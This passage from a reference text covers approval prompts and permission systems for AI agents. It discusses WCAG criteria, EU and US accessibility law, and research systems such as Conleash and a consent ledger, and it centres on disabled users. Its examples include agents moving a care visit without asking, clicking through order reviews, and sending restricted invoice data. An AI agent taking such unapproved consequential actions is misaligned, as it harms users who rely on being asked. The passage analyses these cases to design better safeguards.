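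Observers would record whether participants noticed each prompt, stopped the three bad actions and approved the good ones. They would also record close calls, such as a participant moving to "Approve" and then backing out. The FDA rules out asking people to think aloud during the final test because doing so changes how they behave, so observers would save their questions until the end. If four screen reader users approved the granola because the ingredients came after the button, the developer would move the ingredients and test the new version. Adding a warning to a help page wouldn't count as a repair without evidence that it worked.

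Recruiting by group is essential. If one user in 50 relied on a screen reader, a random sample of 90 people would include about two of them on average, with a one-in-six chance of including none.

Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure how safe a prompt is. A test of that size would reveal a flaw that affects one person in five 96% of the time, but a flaw that affects one in 20 only 54% of the time. Even if all 15 people stopped the bad payment, up to 18% of similar users might still approve it. A developer would need about 80 people in each group to show reliably that screen reader users catch 60% of errors while mouse users catch 80%.

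Developers would also have to decide when to repeat the test. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) gives the example of a company that improves the algorithm in its lesion-detection software without changing the screens. The company needs to send the FDA only a short summary and doesn't have to run a new user test. Skipping the test is less safe for an agent whose model writes its own approval prompts, because a new model may leave out the ingredients even if the buttons stay the same. After each update, an automated check could confirm that the ingredients, recipient and amount still appear, and trigger a new user test if the wording or order has changed.

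## Accessibility standards and law: what they require of a confirmation

Accessibility standards set minimum conditions for a confirmation, and a developer can check most of them without running a user study. The best known are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body for the web. The current edition of version 2.2 dates from December 12, 2024, according to W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2 publication history*.

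WCAG consists of numbered success criteria, which a page either meets or fails. Each criterion has a level, from A (the most basic) through AA to AAA (the most demanding). To conform at AA, a page has to meet every A and AA criterion that applies to it. The laws described below generally don't require more than AA. W3C wrote the criteria for web content in general, so they also cover an approval prompt on a web page.

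### The rule for payments and deletions

Criterion 3.3.4 (Level AA) is the closest WCAG comes to requiring an approval gate. It covers pages that "cause legal commitments or financial transactions for the user to occur", change or delete data the user controls, or submit test answers. As DAISY's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)* sets out, such a page must do at least one of the following:

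- make the submission reversible
- check the user's entries for errors and let the user correct them
- let the user review, confirm and correct the information before it becomes final.

NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 3.3.4* says the criterion is meant to help disabled users avoid serious consequences from a mistake in an action that can't be reversed. In one example from W3C's *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*, a customer places a stock order after the market has closed, and the site warns them about the risks and lets them cancel or confirm.

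Only the third option involves a confirmation. A grocery site that lets customers cancel an order until it ships can meet the criterion without one. The second option, checking for input errors, does little to prevent an agent's mistakes, because the wrong granola is still a valid product and would pass the check.

An agent can also bypass a confirmation that meets the criterion. If a store shows an order review page and the agent clicks through it, the site still conforms, although nobody has reviewed the order. The user is then protected only if the agent has its own confirmation prompt that the user can operate.

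### Auditing an agent's prompt

Suppose a shopping agent runs on a web page and is about to pay for a basket. A box appears in the corner with a picture of the order, the words "Waiting for your approval" and two buttons. A screen reader announces none of this, and the box disappears after 60 seconds. Anyone who presses "Approve" must then prove who they are by fitting a jigsaw piece into a picture.

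| Feature | Criterion it fails | What the criterion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Appears silently | 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) | Software can recognize a status message, so a screen reader can announce it |
| Expires after 60 seconds | 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (A) | Users can turn off, adjust or extend the time limit |
| Shows the order as an image | 1.1.1 Non-text Content (A) | The image has a text alternative that serves the same purpose |
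| Asks for a puzzle | 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (AA) | Users can prove their identity without a memory test or puzzle, with some exceptions |

Under 4.1.3, status messages must be "programmatically determined through role or properties", so the page's code has to label them as status messages. "Waiting for your approval" is a status message because it reports "the waiting state of an application". But W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* excludes new questions that appear on a page, so a developer could meet this criterion by labeling that one line and leaving the rest of the prompt unannounced.

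A better repair is a dialog that takes the keyboard focus, so that keystrokes go to the dialog. Screen readers already announce such dialogs, so 4.1.3 exempts them. WebAIM, an accessibility organization, concludes that a timeout warning that takes focus automatically doesn't fail at Level A or AA. The focus should land on the text rather than on "Approve", or someone who is typing when the dialog opens could approve the order by pressing Enter. The buttons must also work with assistive technology under 4.1.2 (Level A), and standard HTML controls already do, according to UTMB's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*.

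The 60-second limit would shut out some of the users described earlier. The slower switch user needs 43 seconds to open the details and reach "Approve", which leaves 17 seconds for reading. A blind user might need about 75 seconds for a detailed prompt.

Criterion 2.2.1 gives the developer three ways to fix this. The developer can let users turn the limit off in advance, or let them set it to "at least ten times the length of the default setting", which here is ten minutes. Otherwise, the agent must warn users before time runs out, give them at least 20 seconds to ask for more with a simple action, and let them do so at least ten times. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* ranks these options in that order, from most to least helpful. It bases the 20 seconds on clinical experience with people who press any switch. If "More time" were the fifth of eight options in a scanning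 cycle, the slower switch user would take 23 seconds on average to reach it, so any key or switch press should extend the limit.

The criterion exempts limits longer than 20 hours, limits that are part of a real-time event such as an auction, and limits that are essential to the activity. The last exception is open to argument. W3C treats a ticket site's two-minute hold on seats as essential because the seats sell out quickly, but in its next example a similar site lets buyers extend the two minutes. A short limit might be justified when an agent has found the last wheelchair-accessible van of the evening, but it would not be for an ordinary grocery order. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping unanswered prompts in a list where the user can reply later.

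Alternative text such as "grocery order" wouldn't be enough for the picture, since sighted users can read the items and prices. Even with complete alternative text, the prompt would usually fail 1.4.5 (Level AA), which restricts pictures of text. Writing the order as ordinary text solves both problems. The picture may also breach 3.3.4 if the purchase is final and the site relies on the user's review, because a blind user can't do that review. If the store accepts cancellations, the picture does not breach 3.3.4.

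Under 3.3.8, the jigsaw is a "cognitive function test", as are remembering a password and copying out a code. The criterion covers every step in which an existing user proves their identity, even if the step appears only in some situations. At AA, it makes exceptions for recognizing common objects, such as cars in photos, and for recognizing a picture the user supplied earlier. A jigsaw qualifies for neither. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* advises against relying on either exception, because such tests still exclude some people with cognitive disabilities. If users can move the piece only by dragging it, the puzzle also fails 2.5.7 (Level AA), which is a particular problem for people with motor impairments.

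The agent could instead let users confirm on their phone, press a button on a security key, or paste a code. A fingerprint or face scan would also meet 3.3.8. But the European accessibility standard EN 301 549 does not allow biometrics as the only way to identify a user (digitalbarrierefrei.at, *Kriterien für Websites (ab Ende 2026)*, 2026), so the agent should also offer a PIN or security key.

### A usable prompt at the wrong moment

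With these repairs, many more people could notice, read and answer the prompt. It could still appear at the wrong moments, because the criteria mainly cover whether people can use a confirmation and include little about when an agent should ask for one.

Criterion 3.3.4 lists actions that need protection, but its categories are the same for everyone. The shopper with the severe allergy gets no extra protection if the store accepts cancellations. The criterion also doesn't treat a booking as irreversible when the passenger can't replace the van in time. An overnight change to the thermostat probably falls outside its categories, although the heat could injure someone with a spinal cord injury. Each of these could be a missed stop, where the agent should ask for approval but doesn't.

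No WCAG criterion at level A or AA limits the number of confirmations, so an agent could show a separate accessible prompt for each of 30 grocery items. The closest rule is criterion 2.2.4, at level AAA, which requires that users be able to postpone or suppress interruptions. A confirmation can also pass an accessibility audit without giving users enough information to make an informed choice. If the picture of the order omits the ingredients, its text alternative can omit them too, because the text only has to match what sighted users get.

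W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.6 Error Prevention (All) (Level AAA)* describes a stricter version of 3.3.4 that applies the same three options to any page that requires the user to submit information. This removes the fixed categories but still doesn't account for what is at stake for the individual user, and a site can still make a submission reversible instead of asking the user to confirm it.

Fixed categories do make auditing easier, because an auditor can see that a page takes payments but not that the person paying has $40 left until payday. A rule based on personal stakes would be hard to test, and companies might collect health or financial information to comply with it. A more practical rule might require agents to let users add a confirmation to any type of action they choose. An auditor could check for that setting without knowing who needs it.

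W3C is also working on a successor to these guidelines, WCAG 3.0, and published a new working draft in September (W3C, 2026).

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive adopted in 2019, has applied since June 28, 2025. It covers listed products and services, including online shops and consumer banking, from any company that trades in the EU, wherever it is based. The list predates today's AI agents and doesn't name them. A shop's own agent would probably count as part of the online shop, but it is less clear whether the directive covers a general assistant that a customer uses to shop there.

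A recent Finnish decision suggests how regulators might treat an agent that a shop buys from another company. According to meeting notes from W3C's *Nordic Accessibility Community Group*, one retailer relied on an add-on application to make its website accessible, but the regulator, Traficom, found problems that the application could not fix. Traficom said in September 2026 that a service provider remains responsible even when another company supplies all or part of the service. On that reasoning, a shop would be responsible for an agent's prompt that expires too soon, even if another company supplied the agent.

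Companies can show that they meet the Act by following EN 301 549, which applies WCAG criteria to websites, documents and other software. A new version, V4.1.1, came out on September 2, 2026 and moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 (National Disability Authority, *EN301549 published*, 2026). It gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The authority, an Irish public body, expected the citation on December 16, but *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final* (Luken, 2026) gives January 22, 2027.

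In early December 2026, the standard in force is therefore still V3.2.1, which is based on WCAG 2.1 and so lacks criteria 3.3.8 and 2.5.7. The picture of an order that has no text alternative and times out already fails this standard. The jigsaw may fail 1.1.1 if blind users have no alternative, but it does not fail just because it is a puzzle.

EN 301 549 also has rules relevant to permission settings. One clause of V4.1.1 requires that people be able to turn on a documented accessibility feature without the ability it replaces. A screen reader mode that a user could find only by sight would fail this requirement. Another clause requires that users be able to tell by touch or sound whether a toggle is on without operating it. That would help a blind person check, without changing the setting, whether an agent's approval prompts are off.

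French courts have started to hear cases under the Act. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, describes a mid-2026 ruling that gave the supermarket chain Carrefour six months to make its website and app accessible, with a daily penalty after that. Carrefour had argued that it already met 71% of the French accessibility standard. The court focused on whether people could use the site, and a high score is little help to a blind shopper if the payment prompt is in the other 29%. A case against another chain, Auchan, failed because a court applied a revenue threshold from an older French law. The organizations that brought the case have appealed.

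Penalties may not persuade every company to comply. The Nordic group's notes from October mention a European bank that assessed the risk and decided to accept fines instead of working on accessibility. This is a secondhand report about one unnamed bank, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets human oversight and accessibility requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. Article 16 requires providers to meet EU accessibility requirements, including those of the European Accessibility Act.

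These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards first.

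Most agents that order groceries or answer personal email are unlikely to be high-risk. The National Law Review notes that the stand-alone high-risk category covers areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. If an agent rejects job applicants once a recruiter approves, a blind recruiter would need to be able to read the agent's reasons and stop it, so the two duties would work together. But the recruiter answers the prompt while the applicant bears the loss, as with a nurse and a patient. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but doesn't set a threshold for when an agent must ask.

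### US disability law

The web rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local governments' websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, which doesn't include 3.3.8. In April 2026, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* postponed the deadlines by a year, to April 26, 2027 for governments serving 50,000 people or more and April 26, 2028 for smaller ones and special districts. The extension did not change the technical requirements, but Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* reports that the department plans to review them further.

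Title III of the ADA bans disability discrimination by many private businesses, but it has no web accessibility rule like Title II's. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) describes such a rule only as a possible future proposal. Customers can still sue a business over an inaccessible website, though US courts disagree about when Title III covers websites.

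The Title II rule also covers services that a government provides through an outside company, according to Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Extends Public Entities Compliance Deadline for ADA Related Website Accessibility* (2026). If a city of 200,000 people licensed an agent to help residents renew parking permits on its website, the agent's payment prompt would have to meet WCAG 2.1 from April 2027. A private grocery store using the same agent would not have to meet any specific federal web standard.

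## Permissions that depend on the user and the context

Accessibility standards list types of action that need protection, such as payments and deletions, but an action outside those types can still be dangerous for a particular user. Researchers have proposed permission systems that better account for the user and the situation. Some let users write rules, some learn from users' past choices, and others change what the permission prompt offers or explains.

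Suppose a woman with a spinal cord injury needs a care worker to help her out of bed at 8 a.m. Her care agency reads the visit times from a calendar she shares with it and assigns the next day's workers each evening. She asks her agent to find an hour for a call with her bank, and the agent makes room by moving the next day's visit to 11. She can move the entry back with one tap, but if she doesn't notice the change until morning, the 8 a.m. worker will already be with another client, and she will spend three more hours in bed without breakfast or medication. A gate that treats calendar changes as reversible would allow this one without asking her.

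### Contextual integrity

Many of these proposals draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting, rather than on whether the information is secret or public. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five features that matter: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. When the agency learns from the woman's calendar that she needs help at 8, all five fit the norms of home care. If her employer learned the same fact, the recipient and the terms would be wrong. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a user willingly shares medical information to get health advice and an AI system's memory later carries it into a different setting.

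*PrivacyFlow* (2026) applies the theory to an agent with access to mail and calendars. The agent can reveal too much detail, reach too wide an audience, or give recipients enough clues to infer what it left out. A colleague who proposes a meeting at 8:15 doesn't need to know about the user's care worker, but might guess that she has one if the agent replies that "she can't get up before nine". PrivacyFlow has the agent describe each planned flow of information, simulate the consequences on the recipient's side, and judge the flow before it acts. The agent can't withhold everything, because the care agency needs the visit times. The test in *Capable but Careless* (2026) therefore requires computer-use agents to share some information and withhold the rest.

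The theory fits the moved visit less well. When the agent changes the entry, the right agency receives the right type of information on the right terms, but the new time causes harm. A gate that checked only information flows would allow the change. To catch it, designers would have to ask similar questions about actions, such as who relies on this entry and what they will do when it changes.

Norms also describe groups of people, and according to *Privacy Conductor*, researchers often learn them by surveying what a population considers appropriate. If few respondents have care visits, researchers could conclude from such a survey that agents may rearrange calendars freely. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant contexts and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services. Researchers disagree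 about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory.

### Twenty-one proposals

Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents, as described earlier, but most of their paper surveys proposals for user-level policies. They started with 30 papers and systems from 2024 to 2026 and kept the 21 that described a concrete way to set an agent's permissions for individual users. They sorted the 21 by how users state their rules, how the system derives its own policy from those rules, and how it enforces that policy.

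| | Least user control | In between | Most user control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating rules | The user states none | Plain language, security labels, a menu, or structured rules | Any policy, including program code |
| Deriving the policy | The system ignores the user's input | AI predicts the policy or translates the user's rule, or a fixed procedure translates it | The system uses the user's rule exactly as written |
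| Enforcing it | The system relies on the agent to comply | Outside tools, an AI reviewer, AI-written code, or ordinary software | The user decides each case |

A single system can combine several of these. If the woman writes "ask before moving a care visit", a model might translate her sentence into a structured rule, which ordinary software then applies. The software would apply the rule consistently, so any mistake in the model's translation would recur each time the rule was used.

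Twelve of the 21 proposals reduce the work of setting rules. Six of these accept rules in plain language, five predict a policy from context, and one predicts it from past decisions. Eleven of the 21 state their policies in a formal language and twelve enforce their policies predictably, but no proposal does all three.

Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Another two update their policies from the user's decisions but offer no way to prevent or reverse the update. This is a serious gap for people whose needs change, such as someone who has care visits for six weeks after surgery and needs strict rules for that period but probably not afterwards.

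*AC4A* (2026) describes one of the six. A user can ask in plain language to give the agent access to July's calendar, then check the permission the system generates before adding it. But permissions can overlap, so removing one may not end the agent's access. The user has to keep track of the overlaps.

Most of the proposals guard against agents that are misled by hostile text or make things up. The agent that moved the care visit went wrong in a different way, by making an ordinary scheduling decision without knowing what the entry meant to this user.

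### Rules that users write

Yan's August 2026 study had three groups. In one, 34 people approved every action. Another 44 people worked with a model that allowed eight of the day's 18 actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories of action, such as spending money.

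| | Approve each action | Automatic review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules had a blocking rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point difference between the rules group and automatic review was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, but the results were similar among randomly assigned participants.

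The rules blocked so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left the decision to a later prompt. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Only 15 unrequested actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Before the simulated day, participants had also said what the agent should never do in particular cases. They later saw prompts for 56 unrequested actions they had ruled out in this way, and approved 24 of them. Participants in all three groups rated their control highly, even when they were less protected.

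The woman with the care visits could have chosen "never" for all four categories and still lost her visit, because moving an appointment doesn't spend money, publish anything, delete anything or reveal private data. Five of the 18 actions, including a calendar change, fell outside the categories and ran automatically in the rules group.

Yan also built software that applies such rules to real tools. It is more cautious because it asks the user when no rule matches. But it classifies each tool by what the tool can do, not by the details of a request, so it could ask about every calendar change but couldn't ask only about changes to care visits. In a simulation, "never" rules also failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

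Setting the four rules took about 31 seconds, judging by the reported totals, and saved about seven prompts. For the slower switch user from an earlier section, who needs 23 seconds per prompt, avoiding seven prompts would save almost three minutes. Picking four options from a menu might take that user a minute and a half, so broad rules could save more time than they take to set within a day. A narrow rule is harder to write. At ten seconds per character, typing "ask before moving or cancelling a care visit" takes more than seven minutes, as long as answering 19 prompts. A button on the calendar entry to protect it from changes would take much less effort.

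Yan also suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel reversible actions. A calendar change would probably qualify, but the woman would have to notice the countdown and reach the cancel control in time.

### Predicting what a user would allow

If a system predicts users' permission decisions, they don't have to write rules. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and kept the answers of 203. Each participant decided in 20 scenarios whether an assistant could share data with tools such as a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never".

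The predictor combined two models. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the person's age range, education, gender, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past decisions. A second model estimated the person's likely decision from those of people who had made similar choices. The language model then produced a prediction and a confidence score.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Participants had allowed 5,244 of 7,563 decisions, so always predicting "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any past decisions from the user, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, no better than always predicting "allow". With the user's answers from one to four scenarios, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. When it acted only on confident predictions, its accuracy was 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of requests for the user to decide.

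Accuracy varied widely between users. It was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It was 49.0% for one person whose willingness to share varied greatly between areas of life. Suggestions drawn from similar users were also less reliable for the worst-predicted group, and the language model tended to follow them even when they were wrong.

Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people with atypical needs were in the worst-predicted group. Users in that group had supplied fewer past decisions and tended to be less consistent, but their stated attitudes to AI and privacy did not differ significantly from those of the best-predicted group. A disabled person who refuses nearly everything would be easy to predict, but one who is relaxed about most calendar entries and strict about a few would be harder. Other people's choices may not improve the prediction either.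 If one person in 500 depended on calendar entries for care, there would be a 70% chance that none of the 181 people in the predictor's data did.

The predictor was also most accurate for the calendar tool, at 92.0%. That figure is for sharing calendar data, and the study didn't cover moving entries. But if most people also let agents rearrange their calendars, a similar predictor would allow the change to the care visit with high confidence. Wu and colleagues suggest letting the user decide about data on which people disagree widely. That safeguard wouldn't help if nearly everyone else agreed and she was the exception.

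The predictor also had little chance to learn when a person wants to be asked, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers. The woman would want to answer "ask me" about her visits, but the predictor could return the decision to her only if its confidence was low. Morae's proposed threshold, which would be learned from past use, would face a similar problem. A newer language model might predict ordinary choices better, but it would still need some sign that this entry was different.

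### Boundaries instead of a yes or no

Many prompts let users approve either a single action or all future uses of a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, software that sits between an agent and its tools and offers choices in between. For example, when an agent wants to search a folder, the user can allow it to search only that folder or the parent folder too. Conleash turns the answer into a boundary and asks again only when the agent crosses it.

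A boundary has four parts: where the data come from, where they go, whether they are sensitive, and what effects the action has, such as reading, writing or deleting. Call these s, d, t and E. A new request falls within an approved boundary (s′, d′, t′, E′) only if

s ⊑ s′, d ⊑ d′, t ⊑ t′ and E ⊆ E′,

where ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer. Permission to read a folder therefore covers reading a file inside it, but not deleting that file or emailing it to a stranger. A language model fills in the four parts for each request, and ordinary software makes the comparison.

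Users can also write bans in plain language, such as never sending files outside the project folder to anyone external. Conleash blocks a forbidden request even if it falls within a boundary the user has approved.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 sequences of agent actions. It allowed 98.3% of the harmless steps and caught 99.4% of the steps that crossed a boundary or broke a ban. In 50 real sessions from six software developers, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. Claude Code's auto mode detected six, but it looks for dangerous actions and isn't designed to track what a user approved earlier. Li and colleagues labeled the crossings using their own definition of a boundary, so the result shows that Conleash applies that definition well, but not how many of the 291 actions the developers would have wanted to stop.

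Sixteen people then compared Conleash with ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred Conleash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Conleash's remembered boundaries let 41.9% of requests through without a new prompt.

Extra choices can still slow some people down. The switch user who needs nine seconds to reach the second of three options would need 18 seconds to reach the fourth of six. Answering 20 three-option prompts would take this user three minutes, and answering 12 six-option prompts would take just over three and a half. Conleash would save this user time only if its boundaries covered more than half of the requests.

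Whether Conleash would protect the care visit depends on the boundary. If the woman had approved changes to any entry in her calendar, moving the visit would stay within the boundary, because it writes ordinary data to the same place as moving a lunch. If she had approved changes one entry at a time, Conleash would ask about the visit, but also about every other entry. She could instead keep her visits in a separate calendar and approve changes only to the main one, so that an attempt to move a visit would cross the boundary.

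A ban is less flexible. If she banned all changes to the care calendar, Conleash would block the agent even when she wanted its help, and she would have to reschedule a visit herself. The rule language also can't express time limits, so she couldn't allow changes a week ahead but forbid them the evening before. Li and colleagues found that Conleash couldn't reliably enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because the language can't distinguish internal addresses from external ones. In the user study, Conleash correctly enforced 45 of 48 bans. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

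### Prompts that describe the whole consequence

An action can look harmless because the reason to stop it arose several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who is asked about this step alone sees no reason to refuse.

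The Cumulative Consent Ledger records the agent's actions and which files it used to make others. Before a consequential action, it compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. The approval prompt shows the quoted restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a one-sentence summary of the combined effect, with links to the steps behind it. The user then decides whether to approve the action.

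The Ledger's improvement over a conventional prompt, described at the start of this reference, came mainly from the additional facts. A log that listed the same facts in time order cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%. After adjustment, the rate with the Ledger was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Users read the Ledger in 33 seconds, compared with 39 for the log. When a violation depended on links between several steps, the Ledger brought no improvement over the log, and users of each design approved seven of 30 unsafe requests.

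For the woman, a useful prompt would read, "This moves your care visit from 8 to 11. The agency assigns tomorrow's workers tonight." The Ledger could supply the first sentence from its record but would have no evidence for the second, because the agency plans outside the agent's tools. Even the first sentence would help only if the agent stopped to ask. Hossain and colleagues studied what a prompt should show but left open when it should appear.

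The Ledger could also block the move itself, if the woman had told the agent to leave her care visits alone. In tests without participants, its monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, the number it caught of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 69 to 30, and false alarms tripled. Generic warnings about sensitive actions were therefore a poor substitute for the user's own instruction. But she would have to think to give that instruction before asking for help with a call to her bank.

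### How the designs compare, and for whom

No study has compared all four approaches directly. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues built a platform for such comparisons and tested six permission assistants with simulated users. User input improved privacy and security, and automated help reduced mental effort, but no design was best in every context. According to Yan, one of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule that may not suit a later case. If the woman approved moving a lunch, such an assistant might propose a rule that also covered her care visits.

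Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The agents didn't adapt to users' different ways of working with them and produced an overwhelming amount of communication. These findings support giving people a choice, although the study didn't compare permission systems.

None of the studies of the four approaches reports recruiting disabled participants. Yan used a commercial testing service and screened out only people who worked in software. Wu and colleagues used Prolific, Li and colleagues used university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and Hossain and colleagues found volunteers on social media. Some of the roughly 410 participants probably had disabilities, but the papers don't report their results separately. The claims about switch users and the woman with care visits follow from how the systems work,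 and nobody has tested them.

On that reasoning, a boundary around a separate care calendar is the most promising of these methods for her. It takes some effort to set up, but doesn't require the agent to guess why the visits matter. She could also explain her situation to the agent, but doing so carries its own privacy risks.

### Should some stops be fixed for everyone?

User-level policies raise the question of whether users should be able to remove every approval stop. One answer is a short, fixed list of actions for which the agent must get approval whatever the user's settings. Commercial agents already have similar limits, such as Anthropic's ban on purchases through Claude in Chrome.

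One reason for a floor is that it would keep the last check on a large payment in place when a user or a system makes a mistake. Before the Conleash study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Systems that act for the user make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues' predictor would have shared about 15% of the data that users wanted to withhold. A fraudster could also talk someone into turning off a gate.

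Harm to other people is another reason to limit a user's control over an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner point out that a customer service agent works with many users whose aims conflict, so it can't let any one of them decide what it may do.

The reply is that a floor is itself a uniform threshold, and users can't correct a bad one as they could a bad default. Whoever chooses the list will probably have average losses in mind, so it is likely to include payments and leave out calendars. The woman would still lose her visit, and a switch user who pays the same pharmacy every week would have to confirm each payment.

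Adding calendars to the floor would help her, but at a high cost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 20 calendar changes a week. About 2% of ordinary changes are wrong, and each mistake costs $2 to fix. For the woman, one of the 20 changes affects a care visit. That change has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake costs her $500. A prompt catches 80% of errors, and answering it costs most people $0.10 but costs her $1.50.

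| User and rule | Loss avoided per week | Cost of answering | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users, every calendar change | $0.64 | $2.00 | −$1.36 |
| The woman, every calendar change | $40.61 | $30.00 | $10.61 |
| The woman, care visits only | $40.00 | $1.50 | $38.50 |

If one user in 1,000 were in her position, a calendar floor would cost the other 999 about $1,359 a week and save her less than $11. If she instead set a stop only for her visits, it would help her far more and cost the others nothing.

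The objection is weaker if prompts are mandatory only for a short list of rare actions that could badly hurt almost anyone. If someone pays a new recipient more than $1,000 once a month, confirming each payment costs even the slow switch user only $18 a year. But a mandatory prompt helps only if people read it. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so requiring prompts could give weak protection. The rule could instead require an effective safeguard and let the user choose which one, much as the web accessibility rule for payments accepts reversal or error-checking in place of a confirmation. A person who finds prompts exhausting might choose a one-hour delay with an easy way to cancel.

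Another possibility is to let users set their own minimum protections, as Conleash's bans do. A user who later approves a request while tired can't override such a ban, and the ban doesn't restrict anyone else. The 45 bans that worked show that this is technically possible, but the study didn't follow people long enough to see whether they chose the right bans or came to regret them.

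## Telling the agent about a disability: what improves and what it risks

A woman can tell an agent to ask before it moves a care visit without explaining why the visit matters, but she has to think of that rule herself. She could instead tell the agent that she can't get out of bed alone because of a spinal cord injury, and let it work out which actions are dangerous for her. She then wouldn't need to write separate rules for transport, heating and deliveries, if knowing about her injury makes the agent better at judging risk.

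### The same advice, rated with and without the user's circumstances

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question about advice on health and money. They used language models to turn Reddit posts into 48 questions that anybody might ask, such as how to lose weight without a gym. People with experience in healthcare or financial advising then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts, including income, debt, health and family. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these profiles.

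Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer once for a generic user and again for particular clients. The table gives the range of averages across the three models.

| Who the answer was for | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Generic user | 4.98–5.08 | 4.62–5.04 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.12–5.36 | 5.36–5.76 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.01–4.54 | 4.36–4.90 |
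| High vulnerability | 2.82–3.03 | 2.86–3.22 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". One of the invented clients was a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer about losing weight told her to eat less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist. It mentioned disordered eating only at the end, in a general note about seeing a professional. This advice is reasonable for many adults but could trigger a relapse in her.

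The exact size of the drop deserves little weight. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check o3's ratings against human experts. Their instructions also allowed o3 to score an answer one point lower than the rules suggested if the user was highly vulnerable, which could account for about half of the drop. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as poverty, isolation and illness, so the result isn't specific to disability. The study also tested advice rather than actions.

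Still, o3 was doing much the same job as an automatic reviewer. If the girl asked an agent to order a scale and put weigh-ins in her calendar, a reviewer without information about her anorexia would treat the requests as a cheap purchase and a reminder. Asking for her approval would do little good, because she wants both.

### Disclosure narrowed the gap

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They took the facts from two rankings, one by professionals of how much each fact mattered for safe advice, and one by chatbot users of how likely they would be to mention it. The two top-five lists largely overlapped, and the choice of list made no significant difference to the ratings.

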